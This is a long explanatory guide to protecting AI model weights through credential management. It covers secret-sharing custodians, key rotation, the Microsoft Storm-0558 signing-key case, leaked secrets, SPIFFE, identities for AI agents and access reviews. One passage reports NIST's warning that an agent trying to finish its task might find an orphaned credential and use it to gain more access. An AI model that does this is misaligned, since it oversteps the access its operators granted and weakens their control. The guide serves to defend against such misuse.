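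The HSM picks a curve *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *a* and *b* are random and the secret *s* is the height of the curve at *x* = 0. Custodian 1 gets the height at *x* = 1, custodian 2 the height at *x* = 2, and so on. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, here 17, so that the size of a share gives no clue to the secret. Real systems use far larger numbers.

The secret is 7, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. Custodian 3's share is 7 + 12 + 9 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The "fresh share" column uses the same secret with new random numbers, *a* = 9 and *b* = 3.

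| Custodian | Old share | Fresh share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |

For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the recovery formula is *s* = 3*y*₁ − 3*y*₂ + *y*₃. Their old shares give 36 − 6 + 11 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Custodians 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible values for the third share would give a different secret.

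Now custodians 1 and 2 resign and keep their shares. Disabling their accounts makes no difference, since no server checks whether a shareholder still works for the company. Their shares, 12 and 2, still recover the key when combined with any one share from custodians 3, 4 and 5. Of the ten possible sets of three shares, only one is now held entirely by current custodians. Misusing the backup would have taken three serving custodians before the resignations, but now one can do it if the two who left cooperate. A thief who has the two former custodians' shares can also do it by stealing one more.

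The company can fix this by issuing new shares. The three remaining custodians recover the secret inside an HSM, which draws a new curve through it and issues new shares to them and two replacements. The old shares 12 and 2 no longer give the secret when combined with custodian 3's new share, 10, because 36 − 6 + 10 = 40, which leaves 6 instead of 7. Combining two old shares with two new ones would still reveal nothing.

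But the old curve still gives the right secret. If custodian 3 keeps her old share of 11, it can still be combined with the old shares 12 and 2 to recover that secret. All three remaining custodians must therefore destroy their old shares, preferably in front of a witness. If the company can't be sure that fewer than three old shares survive, it has to assume that someone could recover the master key, and it needs a new one.

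Replacing the master key takes little computation, because the HSM only has to unwrap each small data key and wrap it again with the new master key. But the old wrapped data keys may survive in backups, and anyone who has one of them and the old master key can recover the data key and decrypt the weights. The safe response is to generate new data keys too, encrypt the weights again, and destroy the old encrypted copies.

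If someone copies a data key from a server's memory, the master key no longer protects the data encrypted with that data key, and the company has to re-encrypt it with a new one. NIST forbids using a compromised symmetric key to encrypt more data but allows using it to decrypt existing data, which re-encryption requires.

| What has happened | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Two custodians leave, and the others destroy their old shares | Issue fresh shares |
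| Three or more old shares may survive | Replace the master key and data keys, and re-encrypt the weights |
| Someone may have copied a data key | Replace that data key and re-encrypt every copy it protects |
| Someone has copied readable weights, or encrypted weights and their data key | Treat the model as stolen |

Re-encrypting a one-terabyte checkpoint at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, but finding every old copy may take weeks. The old key will still decrypt any copy the company misses.

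Re-encrypting model weights protects them only against a thief who has the old key but hasn't yet copied the file.

### Microsoft's seven-year-old signing key

A stolen signing key is easier to contain because systems check each new token as it arrives. Once they stop accepting the key, the thief can't use it to gain further access. But someone has to retire the key, and nobody at Microsoft did so.

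In 2023 the group Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, attributes the attack to the Chinese government and says the victims included senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, conducted the official investigation. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), it concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. TechTarget reports that 22 customer organisations were affected.

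The key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts. It still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had failed to rotate it (replace it with a new key and disable the old one), as TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack on Exchange* reports from the review. The Board was also concerned that the consumer system had no automated rotation, according to TechTarget.

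The consumer key's age only partly explains how it opened government mailboxes. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the Board's explanation that a flaw in Microsoft's token checks let the key work for business accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the intruders access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

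An inventory with issue and expiry dates would have exposed the old key. The other fault is harder to catch. The inventory would have to list every system that accepts the key's signatures, and someone would have to check the list by sending each system tokens it should refuse. Rotation requires the same list, because an old key stays dangerous until every system on it stops trusting the key.

Nobody has established how the intruders got the key. According to Help Net Security, when the Board reported, Microsoft didn't know how they had got it or when they had discovered that consumer keys worked on business accounts. TechTarget describes the group compromising an engineer's account, but that doesn't show how the key left Microsoft. A year after the review, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred only to methods the company suspected the attackers had used. Microsoft can therefore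 strengthen the likely routes but can't confirm that it has closed the one they used.

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved the signing keys for consumer accounts and Entra ID, its login service for organisations, into hardware security modules (HSMs) with automatic rotation. It reported that by April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which use hardware to shield their memory from the computers that host them. In a later summary based on its November 2025 report, Microsoft said it had moved about 95 per cent of Entra ID signing machines to similar protection.

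These are the company's own figures. In 2026 the public summaries became less specific about signing keys. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's security objectives have reached their target but does not name them. The accompanying post, *Securing our future* (2026), gives percentages for login security and isolated credentials but none for signing keys, so neither summary shows whether the remaining 5 per cent of those machines has moved.

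## How are credentials held by software and AI agents tracked?

An inference server has to prove its identity when it requests that an HSM unwrap a data key, just as an engineer does when she logs in. The server has a service identity, which belongs to software instead of a person. Backup jobs, deployment scripts and monitoring tools have service identities too. So do some AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose each action and carry it out with the tools they can access.

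### No personnel file and no last day

A company can check its staff accounts against the payroll, but scripts aren't on the payroll. Suppose the evaluation engineer wants to test a checkpoint every night. She creates a service account, generates an API key (a long random string that a program sends with each request) and pastes it into a script. This takes ten minutes, and the only record may be a line in the system that issued the key. There is also no departure date to prompt anyone to revoke the script's access. She may stop reading its results in May, and someone may switch off the server in August, but the key works until somebody disables it.

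Teams also copy each other's keys. If two other teams copy hers because it already has the right permissions, the log shows the same account for all three scripts, and she can't disable the key without risking their work.

Each copy of a credential adds potential holders. Besides source code, *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) lists configuration files, test scripts, documentation, dependency files and logs as places where secrets leak. Code repositories also keep old versions of each file, so deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the history. If 300 employees can read the repository, the key has 300 potential holders, even if the inventory lists only one script. If that key opens a weight store, a count of 21 people with access to the store omits everyone else who can read the repository.

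Starting the list from the systems that issue keys is probably better than starting from the teams that use them. An issuing system can usually list the keys it has created, and its logs may show which machines have used each one. Teams can then claim the entries they recognise, and every unclaimed key needs either an owner or an end date. This won't find copies of keys, so the company also has to scan its code, logs and settings for secrets.

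### How many secrets leak

Scanning tools look for strings that match the format of a known type of key or look random enough to be one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a preprint, cites figures, with several caveats, from GitGuardian, which sells such tools and so has an interest in high counts. GitGuardian reported 23,770,171 secrets in code that people added to public GitHub repositories during 2024, up 25 per cent on the year before. Of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned, 4.61 per cent, or about 3.2 million, contained at least one. The total depends on what the detector counts as a secret and how it treats duplicates, and a match doesn't show that the key worked.

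*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) covers Hugging Face and Replicate, two hubs where people share AI models and the apps built on them. On Hugging Face, 132,853 apps, or 14.15 per cent of the total, used secrets of some kind, which implies a sample of about 940,000 apps. Using a secret is normal, but the researchers' detector also found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 apps. RSA private keys were the most common type, with 662 cases, followed by keys for the Chinese cloud service Aliyun (145) and for Hugging Face itself (125). Hugging Face already used a scanner called TruffleHog, which had missed many hard-coded tokens.

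Some tokens must have leaked in several places, because there were more affected apps than tokens. One user had built three apps that all exposed the same OpenAI key. The researchers also searched container images, which package an app with the software it needs, and found 357 different tokens in images on Hugging Face and 393 in images on Replicate. Another 15 apps exposed tokens in their logs, which a scan of source code would miss.

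AI agents can publish secrets too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that a scan of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 strings in the format of an API key from 101 agents. Some may be fake, since a language model can easily write a string in that format.

The share of leaked secrets that still work matters more than the total, but it is harder to measure because someone has to try each one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites earlier research that found many secrets in public GitHub repositories were still valid long after their exposure. Some secrets, called "zombie leaks", keep working even after the owner deletes the repository or makes it private. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials exposed on websites, cites Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, as reporting 12,000 "live" keys and passwords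 in DeepSeek's training data. That figure doesn't measure the share of exposed secrets that still work, and it again comes from a company that sells scanning tools.

None of these figures covers companies' private repositories, where people may be less careful. Secrets can also leak from the systems meant to protect them. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets it stored for users' apps and advised those affected to rotate them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took every secret. But users without a list of the secrets they had stored there couldn't be sure they had rotated them all.

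### SPIFFE, or identity without a stored secret

With workload identity, a program doesn't have to store a secret in its settings, where it could leak. Instead, a platform checks what the program is and where it runs, then issues it a short-lived credential. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and its reference implementation, SPIRE, carries out the checks and issues and renews the credentials.

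SPIRE consists of a central server and a small program on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* uses the word "agent" for the small program, but it has nothing to do with AI agents, so the steps below call it a local helper. For an inference server, they go roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers an identity, "inference server for model A", with the SPIRE server. The entry includes selectors, the conditions a program must meet to receive that identity, such as running from a particular software image under a particular account.
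2. When a machine starts up, its local helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, lists cloud instance IDs and signatures from a security chip among the possible evidence.
3. The inference program starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection inside the machine. It doesn't send a password or key.
4. The helper finds out which program is calling, for example from the operating system or the container platform, and compares the answer with the selectors.
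5. If they match, the program receives an identity document with the SPIRE server's signature. The document can be a certificate, which comes with a private key, or a token. SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, another vendor's page, gives the default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens.
6. The program presents the document to the key management system, which checks the signature against a set of public keys that, according to the vendor Evertrust, SPIRE distributes and updates automatically. The program gets a new document before the old one expires.

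The process checks both the machine and, in the words of CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, "how that workload was provisioned onto the infrastructure". A stolen copy of the program therefore gets no identity on a thief's laptop. This makes some inventory records unnecessary, but others are still needed:

| Record | With a stored key | With SPIFFE |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the secret in code, settings and backups | One entry per copy | None, unless the program has other secrets |
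| Date of last rotation | Needed | Not needed for each program, because renewal is automatic |
| Which program may use the identity | Needed, but easy to omit | Needed; the registration entry supplies it |
| Owner, purpose and end date | Needed | Needed |
| What the identity can reach | Needed | Needed |
| SPIRE's signing keys | Not applicable | Needed, as privileged keys |
| People who can edit registration entries | Not applicable | Needed |

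The count of people who can reach the weights therefore includes anyone who can edit a registration entry, because they can give the inference server's identity to their own program. It also includes anyone who can run a program that meets the selectors, such as the pipeline administrator if the only selector is an account name. A selector that requires an exact hash of the program is stricter, but someone has to update the hash with every release.

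SPIFFE also leaves permissions alone, so the inventory still needs an entry for each rule about which identities may unwrap which keys.

Some outside services accept only a fixed API key, which SPIFFE can't replace. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes a proxy for these services, a separate program that holds the key and attaches it to each request so that the agent never sees it. He adds that a proxy that attaches the key to any request will also do so for a hijacked agent, and that agents sharing one credential behind a proxy look identical in the logs. So the proxy's key needs an inventory entry listing every agent that can use it, and each agent needs its own identity when it connects to the proxy.

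### When an agent acts for an employee

Agents often work for a particular person, and the quickest way to set one up is to let it use that person's login. The log then attributes each file the agent opens to that person, and the agent can access everything that person can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about early agent deployments, says this credential sharing has quickly become common. It also says that a central register of agents is hard to keep when they run locally under employees' accounts.

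A token can identify an engineer and the agent acting for her separately. OAuth is a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, and its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, defines how to issue such tokens. The agent sends the login service the engineer's token and its own. The service checks both tokens and whether the agent may act for her. If the checks pass, it issues a new token with the engineer in the "subject" field and the agent in the "actor" field. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the next token can name the engineer and every agent in the chain.

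A company that uses token exchange can still lose track of its agents. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user. Agents can also be lost if the storage system logs only the subject field, because the entry will look the same as one from a borrowed login.

Thakker would give every agent its own identity. If an agent does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, that identity is enough. If it does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. For example, if an engineer is allowed to read checkpoints A and B and her agent is allowed to read A and C, the agent can read only A when it acts for her.

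He would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, so that an agent's change goes through the same review as a person's. This would preserve RAND's two-person rule for code that loads weights. The advice comes from one practitioner and is untested, but it fits NIST's view that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to whoever operates them.

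### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is developing guidance on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for comments on how to identify agents, how to issue and revoke their keys, and how to link their actions to a human's authorisation. It also asks whether an agent's identifying details should be fixed or last only for one task. A company that creates a new identity for every task might create thousands a day, so its inventory would do better to list each type of agent, its owner and the people who can launch it, and leave the individual identities to an issuance log.

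The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM. SCIM is used to create, update and remove identities across many systems. It is perhaps the most useful of these standards for removing access, since a company could use it to delete an agent's identity everywhere without having to do so by hand in each system.

*Back to the Future* came next and drew on the comments. It warns that an agent trying to finish its task might find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access. A forgotten key in an old log is more dangerous when an agent can search the logs in seconds. NIST is also wary of relying on a human to approve each request, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. A record of such clicks is poor evidence that anyone meant to grant the access.

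In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its own actions.

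These principles are still some way from instructions that a company could follow. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with example systems, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

### An engineer leaves three agents running

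Suppose the evaluation engineer resigns, and the company disables her account at 5 p.m. on her last day. Three agents she launched are still running, each with a valid credential.

| Agent | Credential at 5 p.m. | How the inventory lists it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging agent on her workstation | A copy of her login token, valid until 6 p.m., and a refresh token | As one of her own sessions | It may work until 6 p.m. or later |
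| Report-writing agent in the company's cloud | A token that identifies both her and the agent, valid until 5.20 p.m. | Under the agent, acting for her | It may work until 5.20 p.m. but can't get another token |
| Nightly evaluation agent | Its own SPIFFE certificate, valid for up to an hour | Under the agent, with her as owner | It keeps renewing its certificate |

The debugging agent causes the most confusion. If someone downloads a checkpoint under the engineer's name at 5.30, the log won't show whether she, the agent or a thief did it. The agent also has a refresh token, which a program can trade for new login tokens and which Thakker describes as, in effect, a long-lived secret. The company's login service should refuse the token now that her account is disabled. But if the agent has another refresh token from an outside service with its own accounts, that service may have no record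 that she has left and may still accept it.

The report-writing agent is easier to deal with. Its log entries contain both identities, and its next token exchange will fail because the login service no longer accepts her as the subject. The company still has to check whether the agent passed work to other agents, since their tokens may expire later.

Closing her account doesn't affect the nightly agent, and probably shouldn't, because the agent does a job for the company. But the agent keeps its access for as long as its registration entry exists, no matter how soon each certificate expires. The head of evaluation has to name a new owner or have an administrator delete the entry. After deletion, the last certificate may still work for up to an hour.

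Searching the holder field for her staff number would find only the debugging agent's token, and would list it as hers. The inventory therefore needs two fields for agents beyond the usual ten, "launched by" and "acting for". If the company fills in "launched by" whenever an agent starts, one search will find the two agents that have their own identities. That search may still miss the debugging agent, which she could have started on her workstation without registering it, so someone has to check the workstation too.

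## How is the inventory checked against the people and systems entitled to access?

A good inventory would show that the departed engineer's nightly agent can still read a checkpoint, but not whether anyone still wants it to. To find that out, the company has to reconcile the inventory with the approval record, which separately lists who should have access.

### Two lists and three kinds of mismatch

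Each list is a set of entries such as "engineer 2207, checkpoint A, read". The two lists can disagree in three ways:

- Access without approval: the engineer can read the checkpoint, but nobody has a current approval for it.
- Approval without access: the head of model security approved her request, but the search found no matching credential or grant.
- Access broader than approved: she has approval to read one checkpoint until 12 April, but her grant covers the whole store, lets her write to it, or never expires.

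Broader access is the easiest of these to overlook, because her name is on both lists. A program that compares only names and resources will count her as a match, so it also has to compare the exact rights, their scope and their expiry dates. It has to use the access she really has, including access through groups and indirect routes. Working that out by hand is slow. In a test described in *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023), checking one user's rights over ten folders with the standard Windows screen took 14.47 minutes on average. At that rate, checking 200 users would take about 48 hours.

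Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, use the same comparison to measure the scale of the problem, dividing the number of excessive grants by the number of all existing grants. Ten specialists, each with at least five years' experience of large access systems, estimated this share at 22.8 per cent on average for medium and large organisations. The study did not count actual grants.

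Some differences between the lists will be false alarms. If the company exports the inventory on Monday and the approvals on Thursday, the entries for everyone who joined or left in between will look like errors. If the storage system lists people by email address and the personnel system lists them by staff number, a change of surname can produce one mismatch on each list. It makes sense to export both lists at the same time, match them on staff numbers, and check each difference again before removing any access.

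### Why the approval record needs its own sources

The comparison is worthless if the company creates the approval record from the inventory, because it is then checking the list against a copy of itself. Suppose it has never kept proper approvals, so it exports all 980 current credentials and marks them "approved". All 980 will then match, including those of people who left years ago.

This mistake can be hard to spot. New access-management software may import existing permissions as its starting point, or a company may treat someone's membership of the evaluation group as proof that they belong in it. An administrator who can edit both lists can also add a grant and its approval at the same time.

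To prevent this, the people who run the storage system shouldn't be able to edit the approval record. Where old approvals are missing, the company could ask each manager to write down who needs access before showing them who has it. The company can safely use approvals to create grants automatically, as long as it never creates approvals from grants.

Independent records can still be wrong. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) gives the example of a hospital intern whose job title someone has mistakenly entered as "Nurse". If the hospital grants access by job title, she may get into critical patient records, and comparing her access with her personnel file would not reveal the mistake.

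### 980 credentials and 940 approvals

Suppose a developer finds 980 credentials and has 940 approvals on record, each for one credential. A program matches 905 credentials to approvals, which leaves 980 − 905 = 75 credentials without an approval and 940 − 905 = 35 approvals without a credential. The developer has 110 differences to resolve, although the totals differ by only 40.

| Group | Number | First step | Outcome |
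|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials of people who have left | 30 | Revoke them immediately | Check whether anyone used them after the person left |
| Credentials of people who changed role | 25 | Ask the new manager and the resource's owner | New approval or removal |
| Credentials of programs with no owner | 20 | Use logs to find out what each program does | New owner and approval, or removal |
| Approvals with no credential | 35 | Search again for the credential | Match it, issue it or close the approval |

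The company doesn't need to consult anyone about the 30 leavers, because they have no reason to keep access. If a log shows use of one of their credentials after the holder's last day, the company should investigate it as a possible break-in. The cause may be a forgotten script, but it could also be the former employee or a thief.

The 25 people who changed roles are harder to handle because some may still be finishing work for their old team. For model weights, removing access first and restoring it on request is probably safer. For less sensitive systems, the new manager could have a few days to say whether the person still needs access. Anyone who keeps access needs a new approval with today's date, because backdating it would hide the period when the access had no approval.

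Switching off all 20 ownerless programs at once could stop a backup or a security monitor. If the company can't use the logs to find a program's owner by a deadline, it can disable the program's credential and wait a few weeks before deleting it, so that a mistake can be reversed quickly. The deadline should be much shorter for a program that can read weights.

The 35 unused approvals can hide credentials created later by mistake or by an intruder, because the next reconciliation will count any credential that fits one of them as a match. Some of the approvals may belong to people who are still waiting for access they need. Others may match existing credentials that the search missed, so the company should search again before closing any approvals.

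Some of the 905 matches may also be excessive, because an approval can outlast its purpose, and it takes someone who knows the work to find them. If the specialists' estimate of 22.8 per cent applied here, about 223 of the 980 credentials would be excessive. Even if all 75 unapproved credentials were among them, about 148 would be approved but no longer needed.

### How many credentials did the search miss?

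The 980 credentials are only the ones the company found. If it searched in two different ways, it can estimate how many it missed.

Suppose one search collected lists from the systems that issue credentials and found 900 credentials. Another went through login records and source code and found 800. Both found 720 of the same credentials, so together they found 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different ones.

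The first search found 900 credentials, including 720 of the 800 found by the second, or 90 per cent. If it also found 90 per cent of all the credentials that exist, the total is 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000, usually written as 900 × 800 / 720. Together the searches found 980, so both missed an estimated 20. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

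| | Second search found it | Second search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First search found it | 720 | 180 |
| First search missed it | 80 | 20 (estimated) |

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a credential the first search missed is no harder for the second to find than any other. The second search found 720 of the 900 credentials on the first list and missed 180, a ratio of four to one. The same ratio is applied to the credentials the first search missed. The second search found 80 of these, so an estimated 20 were missed by both.

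This assumption fails when both searches have the same blind spots. Suppose a partner's cloud holds another 100 credentials that neither search covers. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 1,100 and the company has missed 120 credentials instead of 20. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when old, badly documented keys are hard for both searches to find. The overlap then consists mostly of easy cases, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

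The estimate can also be too high if one search mainly covers servers and the other mainly covers laptops, because the two lists will share few credentials. Poor matching has the same effect. If the company fails to recognise 36 of the 720 shared credentials because the lists name them differently, the overlap falls to 684 and the estimated total rises to about 1,053. Even with perfect matching and independent searches, the estimated number of missed credentials would range from roughly 10 to 30 by chance.

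Shared blind spots seem the most likely problem in practice, so it makes sense to treat 20 as a low estimate. The company can reduce the problem by choosing searches with different weaknesses. For example, login records don't show keys that nobody has used, while lists from issuing systems omit keys issued by systems the searchers don't know about. Both searches would still miss an unused key from an unknown system.

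The estimate also doesn't show which credentials are missing. The 35 approvals without a credential are a good place to start looking, since some of them may be for the 20 missing credentials.

### AC-2, the standard US control for accounts

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the US government's main catalogue of safeguards. Its control for managing accounts is AC-2, which NIST left unchanged in its August 2025 update. Going by the wording in STIGViewer's *Account Management* and the list of revisions published by Open Security Architecture, an organisation has to:

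1. decide which types of account it allows and which it prohibits, and assign account managers;
2. set conditions for joining groups and roles;
3. specify the authorised users, group memberships and privileges for each account;
4. require approval from designated people before creating an account;
5. follow a set policy when it creates, changes, disables or removes accounts;
6. monitor how people use accounts;
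7. notify account managers within a set time when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs the access;
8. authorise access on the basis of a valid approval and an intended use;
9. align account management with its procedures for departures and transfers.

AC-2 also requires a review of accounts at regular intervals, and new passwords for shared accounts when someone leaves the group.

Steps 3 and 4 produce most of an approval record, and step 5 produces the changes that an inventory must reflect. But AC-2 covers accounts, so an AI developer would have to extend it to API keys, bearer tokens and copies of the weights.

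In AC-2, NIST lets each organisation set details such as who approves account requests and how soon account managers must be told of a departure. An assessor then judges the organisation against the values it chose. A company that chose 30 days for departure notices could comply fully with that part of AC-2 even if the account manager didn't hear about a departure for a month.

NIST offers optional additions, called control enhancements, that make AC-2 stricter. One uses automation to manage accounts. STIGViewer's *Automated System Account Management* gives examples such as notifying account managers when someone leaves and reporting unusual activity. Another disables or removes temporary and emergency accounts after a fixed time, so that removal doesn't happen "at the convenience of the system administrator", according to STIGViewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*.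 NIST recommends both for moderate- and high-impact systems. A further enhancement disables accounts after a set period of inactivity.

### Three ways to catch outdated access

AC-2 allows periodic reviews, event-driven checks and the removal of unused access. The example of the evaluation engineer who changed teams in March shows how they differ. She last opened the checkpoint on 3 March, and in this version of the example her grant has no expiry date.

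| Method | Trigger | When her old access ends | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-driven check | Notice of a departure or transfer | The day she moves | Contractors and programs outside the personnel system; notices that never arrive |
| Removal of unused grants | 30 days without use | 2 April | Access that a thief or forgotten script still uses |
| Periodic review | A fixed date, here 30 June | 30 June or later | Grants that a reviewer approves without checking |

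Event-driven checks are the fastest, but they can fail without anyone noticing. If the link between the personnel system and the login service breaks, no notices arrive, and an account manager may assume that nobody has moved. Programs need a different trigger, such as the departure of their owner.

Removing unused grants works better for programs because it requires only an accurate record of last use, not knowledge of the program's purpose. Emergency access and keys for yearly jobs need an exemption with a named owner. This method won't remove a stolen key that is used daily, because the key never goes 30 days without use.

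In a periodic review, a manager or system owner confirms or removes each grant. The analyst firm KuppingerCole says organisations typically do this at set intervals, such as every six months, or after events such as a reorganisation. With six-monthly reviews, access that becomes outdated at a random time remains in place for an average of three months before it is reviewed. Removal can take longer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Making Access Decisions*, a guide to its review software, an administrator can set the system to act on each decision immediately or to revoke nothing until everyone has finished and signed off the whole review.

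ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* argues that reviews are most likely to be worthwhile where staff add and remove access by hand. With more automation, the cost of a review may exceed its benefit. That is reasonable for reviews that take managers' time, but it doesn't apply to reconciliation by a program, which can easily repeat it every night. A company that automates access changes needs this reconciliation because a broken notice can go unnoticed.

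The 75 unapproved credentials are a reason to use event-driven checks, an inactivity rule and reviews together. Event-driven checks should have caught the 30 people who left and most of the 25 who changed role. An inactivity rule would catch some of the 20 programs without owners, and a review could find owners for the rest. Only a review is likely to catch an approval that still looks valid but nobody needs.

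### Do reviewers examine what they approve?

The check depends on reviewers paying attention. The best field evidence comes from Groll and three colleagues' analysis of a quarterly review at a large European company. The company asked 855 reviewers to check the permissions of 10,891 employees across 13 systems.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoke access | 887 | 1.2% |
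| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |
| Total | 71,464 | |

Baumer and colleagues contrast the 1.2 per cent with the roughly one-fifth of grants that their specialists would expect to be excessive. The gap doesn't prove that the reviewers failed to examine the grants, because the figures record only what they decided. The specialists were estimating for organisations in general, and earlier quarterly reviews may already have removed much of this company's excess access.

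Groll's team also tried to find individual mistakes. They trained a simple model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the models of all the other reviewers vote on each access grant. Their first attempt failed because almost every model voted to keep almost everything. They then gave more weight to models of reviewers who had judged similar people and permissions, and flagged a decision to keep access if its weighted support fell below 60 per cent.

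The team tested the method on 36,181 decisions about one large application. It flagged 33, and experts at the two companies involved in the project confirmed that 30 of those were wrong. However, the team chose a strict setting to limit the number of flags, and nobody checked the thousands of other approvals, so the test doesn't show how many mistakes there were in total.

Four of the flagged approvals concerned two people who had left the company the month before. Their manager knew this and marked their other permissions for removal, but the system administrator responsible for these four hadn't been told and approved them. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

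A controlled experiment can come closer to answering the question because the researchers know which access grants are excessive. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students in Germany, mostly from business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department. Each student then judged the same 160 grants, half of them legitimate and half excessive. The page contained everything they needed to judge all 160 correctly.

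The student reviewers took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per grant. They kept 56.1 per cent of the grants instead of the correct 50 per cent, and 21.6 per cent of those they kept were excessive. They left a good deal of unnecessary access in place even though they had complete information, no real colleagues who might object and no consequences for revoking too much. Real reviews are harder in most of these respects, although professionals may know their departments better than the students knew an invented one.

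Only two of the 102 participants clearly didn't try. One approved everything and the other rejected everything. Some others may have hurried. The six who took six minutes or less scored 77.1 per cent on the study's accuracy measure, below the 87.2 per cent they would have scored by approving all 160 grants. The measure averages the share of legitimate access left in place and the share of improper access kept out. Across the whole group, though, the researchers found no significant link between time spent and accuracy, so taking longer does not necessarily mean reviewing more carefully.

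The evidence that reviewers leave excessive access in place is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Several of the researchers behind both studies worked for Nexis, which sells access review software, and the experiment used its product. They had a commercial reason to find fault with ordinary reviews, but less reason to report that their proposed improvement didn't make decisions more accurate.

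### Attempts to make reviews work better

That proposed improvement was a default answer. The software preselected "keep" on every grant for one group of students and "revoke" for another. A third group had to choose for themselves.

| Default | Average time | Grants revoked, out of 160 | Excessive share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
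| Revoke | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

The "revoke" default led people to revoke more access, but they also removed more legitimate access, and the differences in quality between the groups were not statistically significant. The researchers then recombined the answers to simulate a default that was always right. With that default, 17.8 per cent of the remaining grants were still excessive, compared with 23.8 per cent when the default was always wrong. Software that recommends the right answer would help somewhat, but people would still reject or miss some of its advice.

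Redesigned screens for access reviews have also had mixed results. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and designed a screen that combines information about users, their jobs, their access and its history. In a test with 340 participants, it was more efficient than two commercial systems in five of seven tasks. It improved accuracy in one task and reduced it in another.

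Giving reviewers fewer decisions may be more effective. Baumer and colleagues suggest limiting a review to grants that have changed or have never been reviewed, spreading the work among more people, and grouping related decisions. A manager could then remove all of a leaver's access in one step. Grouping would also have helped in Groll's case, where the manager and the administrator reviewed the same two people but each saw only some of their permissions.

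An organization could require reviewers to give a reason for leaving sensitive access in place. The specialists thought the extra effort would encourage people to think, but one, who worked in insurance, described a reviewer who typed question marks into every box. Baumer and colleagues also suggest asking a second person to check suspiciously fast reviews, and asking reviewers how well they think they did. In the experiment, the students' ratings of themselves matched their accuracy fairly well.

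A company could also measure its reviewers' accuracy. Groll's team mention that people who pay crowds to label data sometimes mix in items with known answers. An access review could likewise include, say, 20 clearly wrong grants that open only an empty test folder. If reviewers reject 14 of them, they probably miss about 30% of real errors that are equally obvious, and a larger share of subtler ones.

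This kind of review is easier for model weights. The reviewers at Groll's company had about 84 decisions each, many of them presumably about ordinary software. If 21 people can reach a weight store, its owner has only 21 decisions to make, and can spend several minutes on each person and phone their manager if the reason for the access isn't clear.

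## What happens when someone leaves or loses clearance?

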